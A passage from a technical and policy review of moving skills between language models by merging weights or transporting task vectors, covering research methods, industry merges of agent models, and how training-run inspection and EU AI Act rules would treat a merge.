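U is a rotation matrix, so it preserves the size of the change. The team starts with no rotation and trains U by gradient descent on 100 labelled images from each task. In a test with two image models pretrained on different image datasets, adding all eight rotated vectors raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 71.9%.

That is a large gain, but fine-tuning the target directly on the same images gave 72.9%. Training U also uses the answers to the task, and the main comparison doesn't include a random vector rotated in the same way, so it is hard to tell how much of the skill came from the donor and how much from the labelled images.

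### Keeping the entries that agree with the target's gradient

GradFix, the method of Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, leaves the entries where they are and removes those likely to do harm:

1. Run a few labelled examples of the task through the target and compute the gradient for each one.
2. For each weight, let the examples vote on whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss.
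3. Keep the entries of the task vector that go in the winning direction, and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply the result by a coefficient and add it to the target.

For a small change δ to the weights, the loss changes by about g · δ, the sum of each weight's gradient times its change. Suppose the task vector is (+0.3, −0.2, +0.1) and the gradient is (−0.5, −0.4, +0.2). The first entry contributes −0.15, but the other two contribute +0.08 and +0.02, so the full vector lowers the loss by 0.05. GradFix keeps only the first entry, which lowers the loss by 0.15. For larger changes, the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall.

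With one labelled example per class, GradFix raised an image model's average accuracy on five tasks from 54.4% to 64.5%. Fine-tuning on the same examples reached 59.9%, and fine-tuning on all the data reached 94.7%. GradFix also moved task vectors from the language model T5 v1.1 to FLAN-T5, using 50 examples per class. On five tests of how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, the average rose from 43.5% to 58.5%, while adding the vectors without GradFix gave 42.1%. However, these two models are related, since FLAN-T5 was derived from T5 v1.1.

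To find an upper limit, the team chose the entries using the signs from the target's own fine-tuning, which a developer wouldn't have. Accuracy on the image tasks reached 85.7%. It rose to 92.9%, close to full fine-tuning, when they also flipped the signs of the donor's entries that disagreed. The signs alone therefore provide most of the skill, and the 85.7% is weak evidence of how much of it the donor's vector contains.

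### Matching the effect of the change

Models of different widths have weight matrices of different shapes, so neither addition nor reordering is possible. THESEUS, from Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, aims to reproduce what a weight change does to a model's internal activity:

1. Run the same examples through both original models, and record the inputs and outputs of each layer.
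2. Find the rotation T_in that brings the donor's inputs as close as possible to the target's, and a second rotation T_out that does the same for the outputs. If the target is wider, the rotation places the donor's activity inside the larger space.
3. Convert the task vector of each layer: τ_target = T_outᵀ τ_donor T_in.
4. Multiply by a coefficient and add it to the target.

Step 2 has an exact solution. H_A and H_B are tables of the two models' recorded activity. The singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, gives H_AᵀH_B = UΣVᵀ, and the solution is T = UVᵀ. In the two-neuron example, T_in is the swap, which turns (+1, 0) into (0, +1).

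The method needs only forward passes, not gradients. The team chose the coefficient using labelled data, but between models of the same architecture, a coefficient of 1 still raised the score from 60.3% to 71.2%. When they transferred vectors to a wider model, a random vector converted in the same way improved the score by less than half a point, so the benefit in this case came from the donor model.

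When the target had twice as many layers as the donor, they first lengthened the donor by inserting averaged layers between its existing ones. The lengthened donor no longer worked as a classifier, but the converted vectors still raised the target's accuracy by 6.6 points.

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, give up on moving weights altogether. Their method is for models that score how well an image matches a caption. For each image i and caption j, they record how much fine-tuning changed the donor's score:

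D_ij = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning

The table of shifts has the same shape for every model, whatever its architecture. Solving a least-squares problem then gives a change to the target's last layer that produces nearly the same shifts. This requires about 30 unlabelled images per class and the names of the classes. The tests covered 3,360 combinations of six model families and eight tasks, and each gave a target two skills from two other models. Average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 79.1% on the first task and to 72.6% on the second. Tables recorded from the target's own fine-tuning gave 83.6% and 76.7%. The transferred tables brought no gain on two of the eight tasks, recognising car models and types of scene.

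The table compares the methods on image tasks. Each row uses different models and tasks, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Difference between models | Before | After | Fully fine-tuned target | Needed for the target task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | pretraining data | 46.5 | 49.0 | not reported | nothing |
| Trained rotation | pretraining data | 51.8 | 71.9 | not reported | labelled images, gradient training |
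| GradFix | pretraining data | 54.4 | 64.5 | 94.7 | labelled images, gradients |
| THESEUS | pretraining data | 60.3 | 75.5 | 92.3 | images, no gradients |
| THESEUS | width and pretraining data | 58.8 | 69.5 | 90.4 | images, no gradients |
| THESEUS | width and depth | 73.6 | 80.2 | 94.6 | images, no gradients |
| Platonic Task Arithmetic | model family | 61.0 | 79.1 and 72.6 | not reported | unlabelled images, class names |

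Park and Cho also tested the two earlier methods on pairs of models with the same architecture. GradFix raised scores on the two tasks by 13.7 and 16.9 points, but THESEUS gained less than one point on each, far below the 15 points reported in its own paper. The merge coefficient, which scales each vector before it is added, may explain much of this shortfall. Park and Cho used 0.25, which suits GradFix, but in the original tests THESEUS did better at 1.5 or 2 than at 1.

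### Has agent skill moved between unrelated models?

There seems to be no published case of transferring agent skills between very different language models, although one may exist because the field is moving quickly. There is little evidence on language models even for simpler skills. Besides sentence classification, THESEUS moved a summarisation vector from FLAN-T5 to T5 v1.1 and improved the standard overlap score by 36.5%, but those two models are related. It also moved vectors from a T5 model with 3 billion weights to a smaller one and trained a simple classifier on top. The vector added 22 points with 640 training examples for the classifier, but only 4 points with 3,200.

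*Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to merge knowledge from a large language model into a small one with a different architecture. The method compares the models' internal activity to estimate which neurons correspond. The paper reports consistent improvements in low-resource languages and specialised domains, but these are very different from completing a task with tools.

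Agent skills would probably be harder to transfer than image classification skills. Unrelated language models often have different tokenizers and tool-call markers, so the target may have no exact counterpart to the source model's activity at a marker. A partial transfer is also less useful for an agent, because small errors can make a long task fail. Platonic Task Arithmetic can't help, because it doesn't work for models that handle only text.

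For now, a developer who wants to transfer agent skill by plain addition needs a donor from the same family as the target, preferably with the same base. This restriction is mild for anyone using a popular base such as Qwen2.5-7B, because many public agents and specialist models are already derived from it.

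## Who merges agent models in practice, and what do they report?

ByteDance and Ant Group have built computer-use agents by merging specialist models they had trained with RL. Researchers at Meta have merged public tool-calling models, and hobbyists have made thousands of merges of all kinds. Ant Group gives scores before and after merging for two of its three skills, while ByteDance mostly just states that its merged agent kept the specialists' skills. Recent papers suggest that several large developers now combine their specialists by training one more model instead of merging weights.

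### UI-TARS-2: merging to avoid joint training

UI-TARS-2 operates computers and phones by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes, and it can also use a terminal and other tools. With 230 billion weights, 23 billion of them active at a time, it is much larger than the agents in the academic experiments. According to *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team started from one SFT model and ran RL separately for finding information online, general website tasks, browser games, and work with a terminal and tools. They then took a weighted average of the resulting models.

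The team says they didn't train one agent by RL on all the tasks because the tasks differ in the actions they allow, their length and how hard each attempt is to run, which makes joint training unstable and far too expensive. They expected averaging to work because models fine-tuned from one checkpoint tend to be linearly mode-connected. These reasons are plausible, but the team reports no results from a failed joint run and doesn't estimate what one would cost.

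According to the team, merging preserved each specialist's performance, and on tasks that need several skills the merged model did almost as well as the best specialist. The team gives no merging coefficients or comparison of scores to support this. Its main results compare the final model with its SFT starting point and with other companies' models. On AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks, the score rose from 64.6 for the SFT model to 73.3 for the final model. The team credits RL with this rise, but if 73.3 is the merged model's score, merging may also have raised or lowered it. The team's conclusion says that specialised versions can reach the highest scores on individual benchmarks, but not how much higher.

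ByteDance also trained one agent by RL to search for information both through the screen alone and with extra tools. On screen-only tasks, this agent beat one trained only on the screen, despite training on half as much screen-only data. The team concludes that merging is more efficient and that joint training transfers more between skills. The second claim isn't well supported, because they compared the jointly trained agent with single-skill agents and not with a merge of them.

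### UI-Venus-1.5: scores before and after merging

*UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's Venus team, provides much better evidence. The previous version of UI-Venus used separate models for operating phones and for grounding, which means finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. The team wanted a single model because it is easier for users to run.

They began with Qwen3-VL models of three sizes and trained each on 10 billion tokens of data about screens and apps. They then used RL to train three specialists from these models, one each for grounding, websites and phones. The website and phone specialists were also trained on live websites and devices. Finally, they merged the three specialists with TIES, which drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts where specialists changed the same weight in opposite directions.

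The table gives success rates in percent. ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding in professional software, and AndroidWorld has 116 phone tasks. The specialist is the grounding model for ScreenSpot-Pro and the phone model for AndroidWorld.

| Model and merging method | ScreenSpot-Pro, specialist | ScreenSpot-Pro, merged | AndroidWorld, specialist | AndroidWorld, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, TIES | 59.0 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 55.6 |
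| 8 billion weights, TIES | 70.0 | 68.4 | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| 30 billion weights, TIES | 71.0 | 69.6 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| 30 billion weights, weighted average | 71.0 | 68.1 | 75.5 | 73.2 |

Merging with TIES lowered grounding accuracy by 1.3 to 1.6 points at every model size, which the team calls a minor trade-off. The specialists had gained only 6 to 7 points from RL, so the merged models lost about a fifth of that gain. The smallest model also lost about a fifth of its RL gain on AndroidWorld.

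The two larger models improved on AndroidWorld after merging, and the team suggests that knowledge from the other tasks helped. But the larger gain, 2.1 points, is only two or three of the 116 tasks, and the smallest model's loss is only about five, so these results don't show clearly whether merging helps or hurts.

The team also writes that TIES "always performs better than Linear Merge", their name for a weighted average. They give figures for only one of the three sizes and don't give the weights they used. On AndroidWorld, the difference is again about five tasks.

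There is no such comparison for websites. The largest merged model scored 76.0% on part of WebVoyager, a test on real websites, while Holo2, a rival model of the same size, scored 83.0%. Without the web specialist's score, we can't tell whether the merge caused any of this gap. The team also didn't train a single model on all three skills for comparison.

These losses are much smaller than the 12 points that Shao and colleagues' merged agent lost on Android tasks. The Venus specialists have more in common than the models Shao and colleagues merged, since all three work with screens and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of screen data. The largest model already scored 67.1 on AndroidWorld after that shared training, and merging was unlikely to undo what it had learned.

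### Souper-Model: averaging public tool-calling models

Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Souper-Model*, merged models that other teams had already trained. All of them descend from Llama 3 and specialise in calling functions. The work, done at Meta, uses a weighted average, but chooses the models and their weights from scores on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard:

1. Compare the leaderboard's categories. Models that do well on one kind of multi-turn task usually do well on the others (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98), but this says little about how they handle single requests collected from real users (0.07).
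2. For each category that correlates weakly with another, pick the best model.
3. Try every set of weights from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, that adds up to 1. Also try equal weights.
4. Keep the average with the best overall score.

With three models, step 3 means testing 36 sets of weights as well as the equal one. For the models with 8 billion weights, the best result was

θ = 0.7 θ_xLAM + 0.2 θ_ToolACE + 0.1 θ_watt

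The merge of the 70-billion-parameter models was 0.5 xLAM, 0.3 watt-tool and 0.2 CoALM. The table gives leaderboard accuracy in percent.

| Model | 8 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (xLAM-2) | 72.37 | 78.45 |
| All candidates, equal weights | 69.80 | 68.33 |
| Three chosen models, equal weights | 74.01 | 78.40 |
| Three chosen models, best weights | 76.50 | 80.68 |

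The best merges beat the best single models by 4.1 and 2.2 points. But the benchmark has no separate validation set, so the team chose the merging weights using the same leaderboard scores they report. At 70 billion parameters, an equal average of the chosen models did no better than xLAM alone, so the entire gain depends on that tuning. The smaller merge is more convincing because it gained 1.6 points with equal weights, although the team also used the leaderboard to choose which models to merge.

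Maiti and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting. They tested the merged models on common sense, instruction following and reasoning and found no serious losses, which suggests that merging did not damage other skills. Only new function-calling tasks could show whether the leaderboard gains are real.

They also ran an experiment that avoids much of this problem. About 500 of their own models averaged 49.9% on the leaderboard, while about 100 random merges averaged 52.8%. This is better evidence that averaging helps with function calling in general, but it doesn't show that a merge will beat the best available model.

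The results by category show what the smaller merge gained.

| Model (8 billion weights) | Multi-turn tasks | Real users' requests | Recognising that no function fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 69.5 | 66.5 | 62.7 |
| ToolACE | 35.8 | 80.2 | 89.9 |
| watt-tool | 39.5 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| Best weighted average | 70.0 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| TIES | 0 | 55.8 | 74.4 |

The merged model was much better than xLAM at handling real users' requests and recognising when not to call a function, both of which were weaknesses of xLAM. It gained only half a point on multi-turn tasks, which are the closest to an agent's work and which xLAM already handled well.

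Merging with TIES or DARE reduced the multi-turn score to zero, as twelve standard methods had done in Li and colleagues' experiment with a Llama tool agent. Maiti and colleagues blame conflicting weight changes. They found that the three models' changes had conflicting signs for 53% of the weights, and for 82% of those with the largest changes. But if all three models had changed every weight, random signs would conflict 75% of the time, so 53% is lower than chance would give and 82% is only a little higher.

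The TIES merge may also have used poor settings. It scored 8.5% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, while its parents scored 33% to 34%, so merging damaged general knowledge as well as tool use. Agarwal and colleagues had found TIES sensitive to its settings in their tests.

Cohere also used merging to develop Command A, a 111-billion-weight language model for businesses. Maiti and colleagues describe how the company trained seven expert models and merged them, using about 500 measurements to set the proportions of the merge.

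### Merged models on Hugging Face

Most public merges are on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Anyone can make one with MergeKit, a free toolkit that supports many merging methods and runs even on ordinary processors with little memory. By early 2024, people had used it to merge thousands of models, according to its developers in *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024).

Researchers still use MergeKit. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) uses its "passthrough" method, which combines some layers from a base model with some from its chat version without changing the weights in any layer. A model labeled a "merge" on its page may therefore not have been made by adding or averaging weights.

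Merging models with different skills is popular among hobbyists because it doesn't require the original training data. *Model Merging* (2026) calls this by far the most common kind of merging in the open-source community, while companies have mostly adopted another kind.

Merges are nevertheless a small share of the models people upload. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found merges "considerably more rare" than fine-tuned, compressed or adapter versions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16% and compressed models for 4%. It lists these as the three most common types, so merges probably made up less than 4%.

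Such figures could be too low because they depend largely on what developers disclose. Laufer and colleagues could count a model as a merge only if its page listed its parents. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models uploaded by January 2025. More than half had no entry for how the developer derived them, such as by fine-tuning or merging.

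Ajibode and colleagues trained a program to use each model's configuration file and tags to predict the missing entries. The predictions raised the number of family histories they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. Many merges that had looked like single steps turned out to belong to longer chains of changes. These histories are partly guesses, but they suggest that much of what developers have done is missing from the public record.

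Developers can also describe a merge in a model card, which explains what a model is and how to use it. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models. A derived model's card was typically about half as long as its parent's, so information tends to get lost as people build on each other's models.

No published study seems to have counted how many merged models have model cards that name both the parents and the merge coefficients. Some cards do name the parents, and *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) uses those cards to reconstruct long sequences of merges. This only works for models whose developers disclosed the parents.

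The developer tripplet-research describes its small model Agent 1.2e, in the model card, as an equal average of Qwen2.5-0.5B and its instruction-tuned version. The card also explains why a third model, with 32 layers instead of 24, could not be included. But the developer left the structured data fields empty, so a study that relies on those fields would miss the merge. The name is also misleading, because neither parent is a specialised agent and the merge is equivalent to the base model plus half of the instruction-tuning task vector.

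Maiti and colleagues argue that anyone who releases a merged model should describe the merge in detail. Otherwise, researchers who study how the model works internally may get confusing results without knowing why.

### Training one model from several teachers

Another method now popular with large developers for combining specialists is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They first train a specialist for each subject, as they would for a merge. They then train one more model, the student, on tasks from all the subjects. The student attempts each task and learns from the judgement of the specialist in that subject, just as Zhong and colleagues' small agents learned from a teacher's judgement of their attempts.

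Several of the largest developers have chosen distillation rather than merging to combine specialist models. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) lists DeepSeek and NVIDIA among the developers that described using distillation this way in 2026. Ant Group still merged its UI-Venus specialists that year.

Merging works best when the specialists' weights are still close together. *Branch and Consolidate* is about specialists that have moved far apart, and it describes the gains from merging language models as less reliable. It cites Hitit and colleagues for this, but they merged arbitrary public models, which is weak evidence about merging a few agents that one developer trained to be merged.

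Distillation also lets the student learn from its own attempts, including its mistakes, so its training resembles what it will do in use. A merged model gets no such practice unless the developer trains it further.

The two methods also work together. In *Branch and Consolidate*, the student starts as a merge of the specialists, which makes its attempts more like theirs. This should make the teaching more useful, because a specialist may have little to teach about an attempt it would never have made. A frozen copy of the merged model also serves as a teacher, to stop the student from forgetting what it knew at the start. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA similarly uses an earlier version of the student to teach subjects that no specialist covers.

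*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) distills five specialists that work with images, including one that operates computer screens. They all come from the same Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion weights, so they could also be merged. Each was the best of the five in its own area and weaker in the others, which is the usual reason to combine specialists.

Distillation takes much more work than merging because it requires another training run, with tasks for every subject and a specialist to score each attempt. It isn't clear that agents always benefit enough to justify this. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, a student taught by two specialists clearly beat a plain average of those specialists for only one of three pairs. When the team had trained the specialists to merge well, averaging beat distillation for all three pairs.

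## What can inspecting training runs show about a merged model?

Inspecting a developer's training runs shows what that developer trained, but merging weights involves no training and leaves few of the records that inspectors look for. If the developer declares the merge, an inspector who has the parent models can usually check it in minutes. That check doesn't show how the parents learned their skills, and other developers may have trained them in other countries or before any rule applied. Researchers have designed checks for training runs but don't seem to have tested them on merges, so we have to infer from how the checks work what they would show about a merged model.

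### What inspectors would look for

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system for detecting forbidden training runs that use large numbers of data-centre chips. The chips would save copies of the weights held in their memory at random times. For each run, the developer would keep a transcript of the training data, the settings and a series of intermediate weights (checkpoints). If the transcript does lead to the saved weights, inspectors can use it to learn how much computation the run took, what the data contained and what share of the steps used RL. They can also test the resulting model on agreed benchmarks.

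Some training records would be especially revealing for an agent. SFT leaves recorded sessions, with tool calls and their results. RL leaves task environments, such as a simulated shop, and the code that computes the reward. For example, Tang and colleagues penalized failed tool calls and running out of turns, so a reader of their reward code could see that the run taught tool use over several steps. A declared recipe, which lists the starting model and each training stage, shows how these records fit together.

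The records inspectors need depend on the rule they are enforcing. The Future of Life Institute's proposal depends on a model's generality, intelligence and autonomy, so inspectors would need evidence of all three. Training data, reward code and environments could show whether a developer had trained a model for autonomy. Scher and colleagues' proposed limits apply to both tools and agents, and inspectors would mainly need a reliable count of operations.

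Shavit gives an example of a rule that combines the two approaches. It bars developers from training a model beyond a set score on certain benchmarks if the model has had more than a set amount of RL for writing code. A similar rule could permit tools and restrict agents by limiting RL in many-step environments. But a merged model could have an agent's skills even if its developer had never run any such RL.

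### How inspectors could check a training record

An inspector could repeat the whole training run, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Small hardware effects also prevent a repeated run from ending with exactly the same weights.

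An inspector can instead repeat a few segments of the run. Starting from a checkpoint V, the inspector retrains on the declared data, gets weights Ŵ, and compares them with the declared next checkpoint W:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / [½(‖Ŵ − V‖ + ‖W − V‖)]

If the developer trained a segment as declared, the error should be small. Suppose instead that the developer added a task vector partway through the run. If training moved the weights by 1 unit and the task vector moved them by another unit at right angles, the error would be 1 / [½(1 + 1.41)], or about 0.83. This test should therefore expose an undeclared merge, but only if the inspector happens to repeat the segment that contains it.

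Choi and colleagues also developed a test that needs less computation and can cover every segment. They found that language models fit their most recent training examples unusually well, and the effect fades as training continues. An inspector can measure how much the model's fit improves over a segment, both for the declared examples and for examples it has never seen.

Suppose the improvement is below some threshold for 10% of the unseen examples. If the developer had skipped all the declared data, about 10% of the declared examples would fall below that threshold too. If only 4% do, the developer could have skipped at most about 40% of the data. A checkpoint made by arithmetic instead of training should usually fail this test. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run, but they may not catch every false record.

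Inspectors also need to know which weights a run started from. A developer could declare the finished weights as the starting point, and the record would show none of the training. For training from scratch, Choi and colleagues propose setting the random starting weights in a way inspectors can verify. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so inspectors need that model's history as well. If the starting model is a merge, even an accurate record of the fine-tuning won't show where an agent skill came from.

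*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a way for countries that don't trust each other to run such checks. They would rerun parts of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, which would ideally report only whether the declaration was correct. The main drawback is that the rerun needs access to the developer's code, which a government may regard as one of its most sensitive secrets.

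*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds limits on what counts as a valid declaration. For example, training code should have the structure of gradient descent, and a developer should not be able to present joined segments of different runs as one run. A merge doesn't have the structure of gradient descent, so inspectors would need a separate category for declaring merges.

### What a merge costs and what records it leaves

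Merging takes far less computation than training. The table compares three steps for a model with 8 billion weights. The two training figures use a formula from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which estimates training operations as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. The SFT example has 30,000 sessions of 20,000 tokens, or 600 million tokens. The pretraining example uses 36 trillion tokens, the amount the guidelines report for two smaller models. The last column uses the speed Shavit assumes for an H100 chip, 10¹⁵ operations per second.

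| Step | Calculation | Operations | Time on one H100 at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one task vector | 3 × 8 × 10⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | 24 millionths of a second |
| SFT on 30,000 sessions | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁸) | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 8 hours |
| Pretraining | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 55 years |

SFT takes about 1.2 billion times as many operations as the merge. The merge still takes minutes, because reading and writing the model files takes much longer than the arithmetic.

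Real SFT runs can use far more compute than this example. Training Wang, Zhou and colleagues' coding agent, also on 30,000 sessions, took about 960 processor-hours. At the speed in the table, that is at most 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, still below the 10²² at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. A rule that covers only large runs would therefore cover neither this agent's fine-tuning nor any merge. Merging makes more difference under a rule that also covers small fine-tuning runs.

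Shavit acknowledges that chip monitoring isn't suited to small runs. Inspectors would need to check 243 chips a year at a developer with 1,000 chips to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's within 30 days. The SFT run in the table is about 11,000 times smaller than GPT-3's. Shavit's calculation assumes that each chip saves its weights about once every ten days, so an eight-hour run on one chip would have a 3% chance of leaving a saved copy.

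Running the merged model might still leave a trace. Shavit suggests that inspectors could also check saved weights from models that are running but not training. At the same rate, a monitored chip that ran a merged model for a month would have a 95% chance of saving some of the model's weights. If inspectors checked that chip, the developer would have to explain where the weights came from. Shavit leaves personal computers out of the system because monitoring them would mean surveilling private citizens.

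The next table compares the records that fine-tuning and merging would normally leave. The comparison is inferred from how the two methods work, since no study seems to have examined a developer's records after a merge.

| Record | Fine-tuning | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | hours or days on specialised chips | minutes on an ordinary computer |
| Training data | recorded sessions or practice tasks | none, but some methods use calibration data |
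| Reward code | yes, for RL | none |
| Task environments | yes, for RL | only if the developer uses them for calibration or tests |
| Checkpoints | usually a series | none |
| Recipe | data, settings, starting model | parents, method, coefficients |
| Test results | usually | usually, often for several candidates |

Elaborate merges leave more evidence. The M2A team, for example, ran its agent on practice tasks for calibration and used 16 processor-hours in all. An inspector would find the tasks and the recorded sessions, although the team did not train on them. For each merge of three models, Maiti and colleagues tested 37 sets of coefficients on a function-calling benchmark. Such tests suggest that a developer wanted the model to use tools, but they don't prove it, since a developer might run the same tests to check for dangerous abilities.

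### Recomputing a declared merge

A declared merge is much easier to check than a training run. In the weighted merges that *MergePrint* (2024) describes, the base model, the parent models and the coefficients fully determine the merged model. An inspector who has all of these can repeat the merge and compare the resulting weights with those of the developer's model.

In the earlier example with four weights, the developer declares that the merged model is the medical model plus the whole tool-use vector.

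| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model the developer submitted | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Recomputed with coefficient 1 | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Recomputed with coefficient 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The submitted model matches what the developer declared. If the developer had declared a coefficient of 0.5, three of the four weights would not have matched. In a real model, if a single coefficient accounts for all eight billion weights, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

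An inspector needs no training data to repeat a simple merge. The result should match the developer's model almost exactly if the software, number format and rounding points are the same. Some methods require more information. DARE drops weight changes at random, so the developer has to record the random seed. For RegMean++ or M2A, the inspector would also need the calibration data, and the check might take hours of computing time.

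Any rule should also limit the number of settings a developer can choose. A method with a separate coefficient for every weight, such as the one Li and colleagues used, could turn almost any pair of parents into almost any model. A match would prove very little unless the inspector also checked how the developer arrived at the coefficients.

Checking a merge may raise fewer secrecy problems than checking a training run, because the software for common merges is public, and so are many parent models. If a parent is private, the inspector needs its weights, which can be as sensitive as training code. The trusted data centre described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* could in principle repeat the merge and report only whether the result matched the model being inspected.

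Recomputing confirms a declared merge but doesn't find undeclared ones. To find those, inspectors would have to look for evidence in the weights or in how the model behaves.

### Tracing how the parents were trained

A correct sum shows which parent models a developer used, but not what they learned or how. Wang, Xu and colleagues built their picture-searching model from Search-R1, a public download. An inspector who looked only at the team's work would find the merge and some tests, but not the RL run that taught Search-R1 to search. For M2A, the inspector would find the SFT run for the coding agent, but not the training of DeepSeek's reasoning model.

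The case for inspecting training runs is that someone must have trained the donor. If the rules also covered that developer, inspectors could have seen the recorded sessions, reward code and environments when the donor was trained. ByteDance and Ant Group each trained all the specialists they merged, so an inspector with access to either company's records would find an RL run for each specialist, and the merge would hide very little.

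The need for a shared base also narrows the search. If a company has never released its base model and nobody has stolen it, any donor that is easy to merge must come from the company itself or from someone it gave access to. Inspecting training runs should therefore work best for closed models.

Inspecting training runs works much less well for open models such as Qwen and Llama. Anyone can fine-tune them, and many agents built on them are already public. Shavit notes that people can copy a trained model's weights without being detected. A new inspection system also can't produce records that a donor model's developer never kept, or compel developers in countries that haven't joined to cooperate.

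People can already use a public donor agent without merging it. Merging therefore affects safety mainly when the merged model is more capable than the donor, and the evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Cao and colleagues' merged models were only about as good at tool calling as their donors, but M2A's merged agent solved more coding problems than the agent it came from. The most worrying case would be merging a modest public agent with a much stronger model built on the same base.

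Developers of donor models might also be able to prevent merging. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes an ideal defence as one that lets a model work normally by itself but makes it break down when merged. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) works on such a defence, and argues that merging after release creates a "governance gap" because it can obscure where a model came from. This kind of defence could protect future donor models, but not copies people have already downloaded.

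### How European rules treat a merge

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission normally counts a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it also requires the provider to assess and reduce that risk. The 8-billion-weight model in the cost table took 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would count as general-purpose but fall below the threshold for systemic risk.

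The legal consequences of a merge depend on who makes it. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions weight merging as one reason models are hard to tell apart. A company that merges its own specialist models has therefore probably not created a new model in the legal sense, but it must keep the original model's documentation up to date.

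Someone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the table, that threshold would be about 5.8 × 10²³ operations.

It isn't clear what to count for a merge. The table gives three possible readings, which are not the Commission's own.

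| What counts as the modification | Operations | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic of the merge | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | practically zero |
| The donor's fine-tuning | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% |
| All the donor's training, including pretraining | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

Only the last reading takes the merge over the limit, and that reading counts pretraining that the donor shares with the target. The European Commission says the compute used to train merged weights should count towards a model's cumulative total, which determines whether the model reaches 10²⁵. But for models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, which makes the last reading less likely for a small model.

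The rule for cumulative compute also differs for merging and distillation. A developer who merges specialist models must count the compute used to train them, but a developer who distills them into a new model does not have to.

The one-third figure is only a guide, though. The Commission's explanation is that a modification this large should change a model significantly, which doesn't rule out significant changes from smaller ones. The Commission also assumes that modifications "typically involve training the model on some amount of additional data", but a merge doesn't. If adding a task vector turned a tool into a capable agent, a regulator could argue that the model's capabilities had changed significantly, however little compute the merge used. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

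A regulator could instead measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests scoring the original and the modified model in four broad areas of ability and adding up the differences. If the scores went from 3, 3, 2 and 3 to 3, 4, 4 and 3, the total change would be 3. Policymakers would still have to decide how large a change makes a new model.

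This measure would work for a merge as it would for any other modification. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues chose it to detect broad changes, and it could miss a model that had improved only at using tools. They also discuss indicators that take less work to measure, such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning, but these would be close to zero for a merge. The distance that a merge moves the weights would be a poor substitute for compute, because Ren and colleagues found that moving them equally far in a random direction hardly affected performance. Pacchiardi and colleagues' list of modifications that change behaviour, which they note is incomplete, includes fine-tuning, removing knowledge and compressing a model, but not merging.

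The rules may not help much with tracing donors either. Most people who fine-tune an open model use far less than a third of the compute originally used to train it, so they don't count as providers under the Commission's guide and don't have to document their training. Even a provider is exempt from most documentation if it releases the model under a free, open licence, doesn't charge for it, and the model poses no systemic risk. The provider must still publish a summary of the training content, which might reveal that recorded agent sessions were used.

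### Duties that start with training or with release

Most of the European duties start when a model is released, so they can apply to a merge even if there is no training run to inspect. According to the European Commission, placing a model on the market includes, for example, uploading it to a public site or offering access online. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and order a recall. The main duty that can apply before release is to notify the Commission when a provider expects a model's training to pass 10²⁵ operations.

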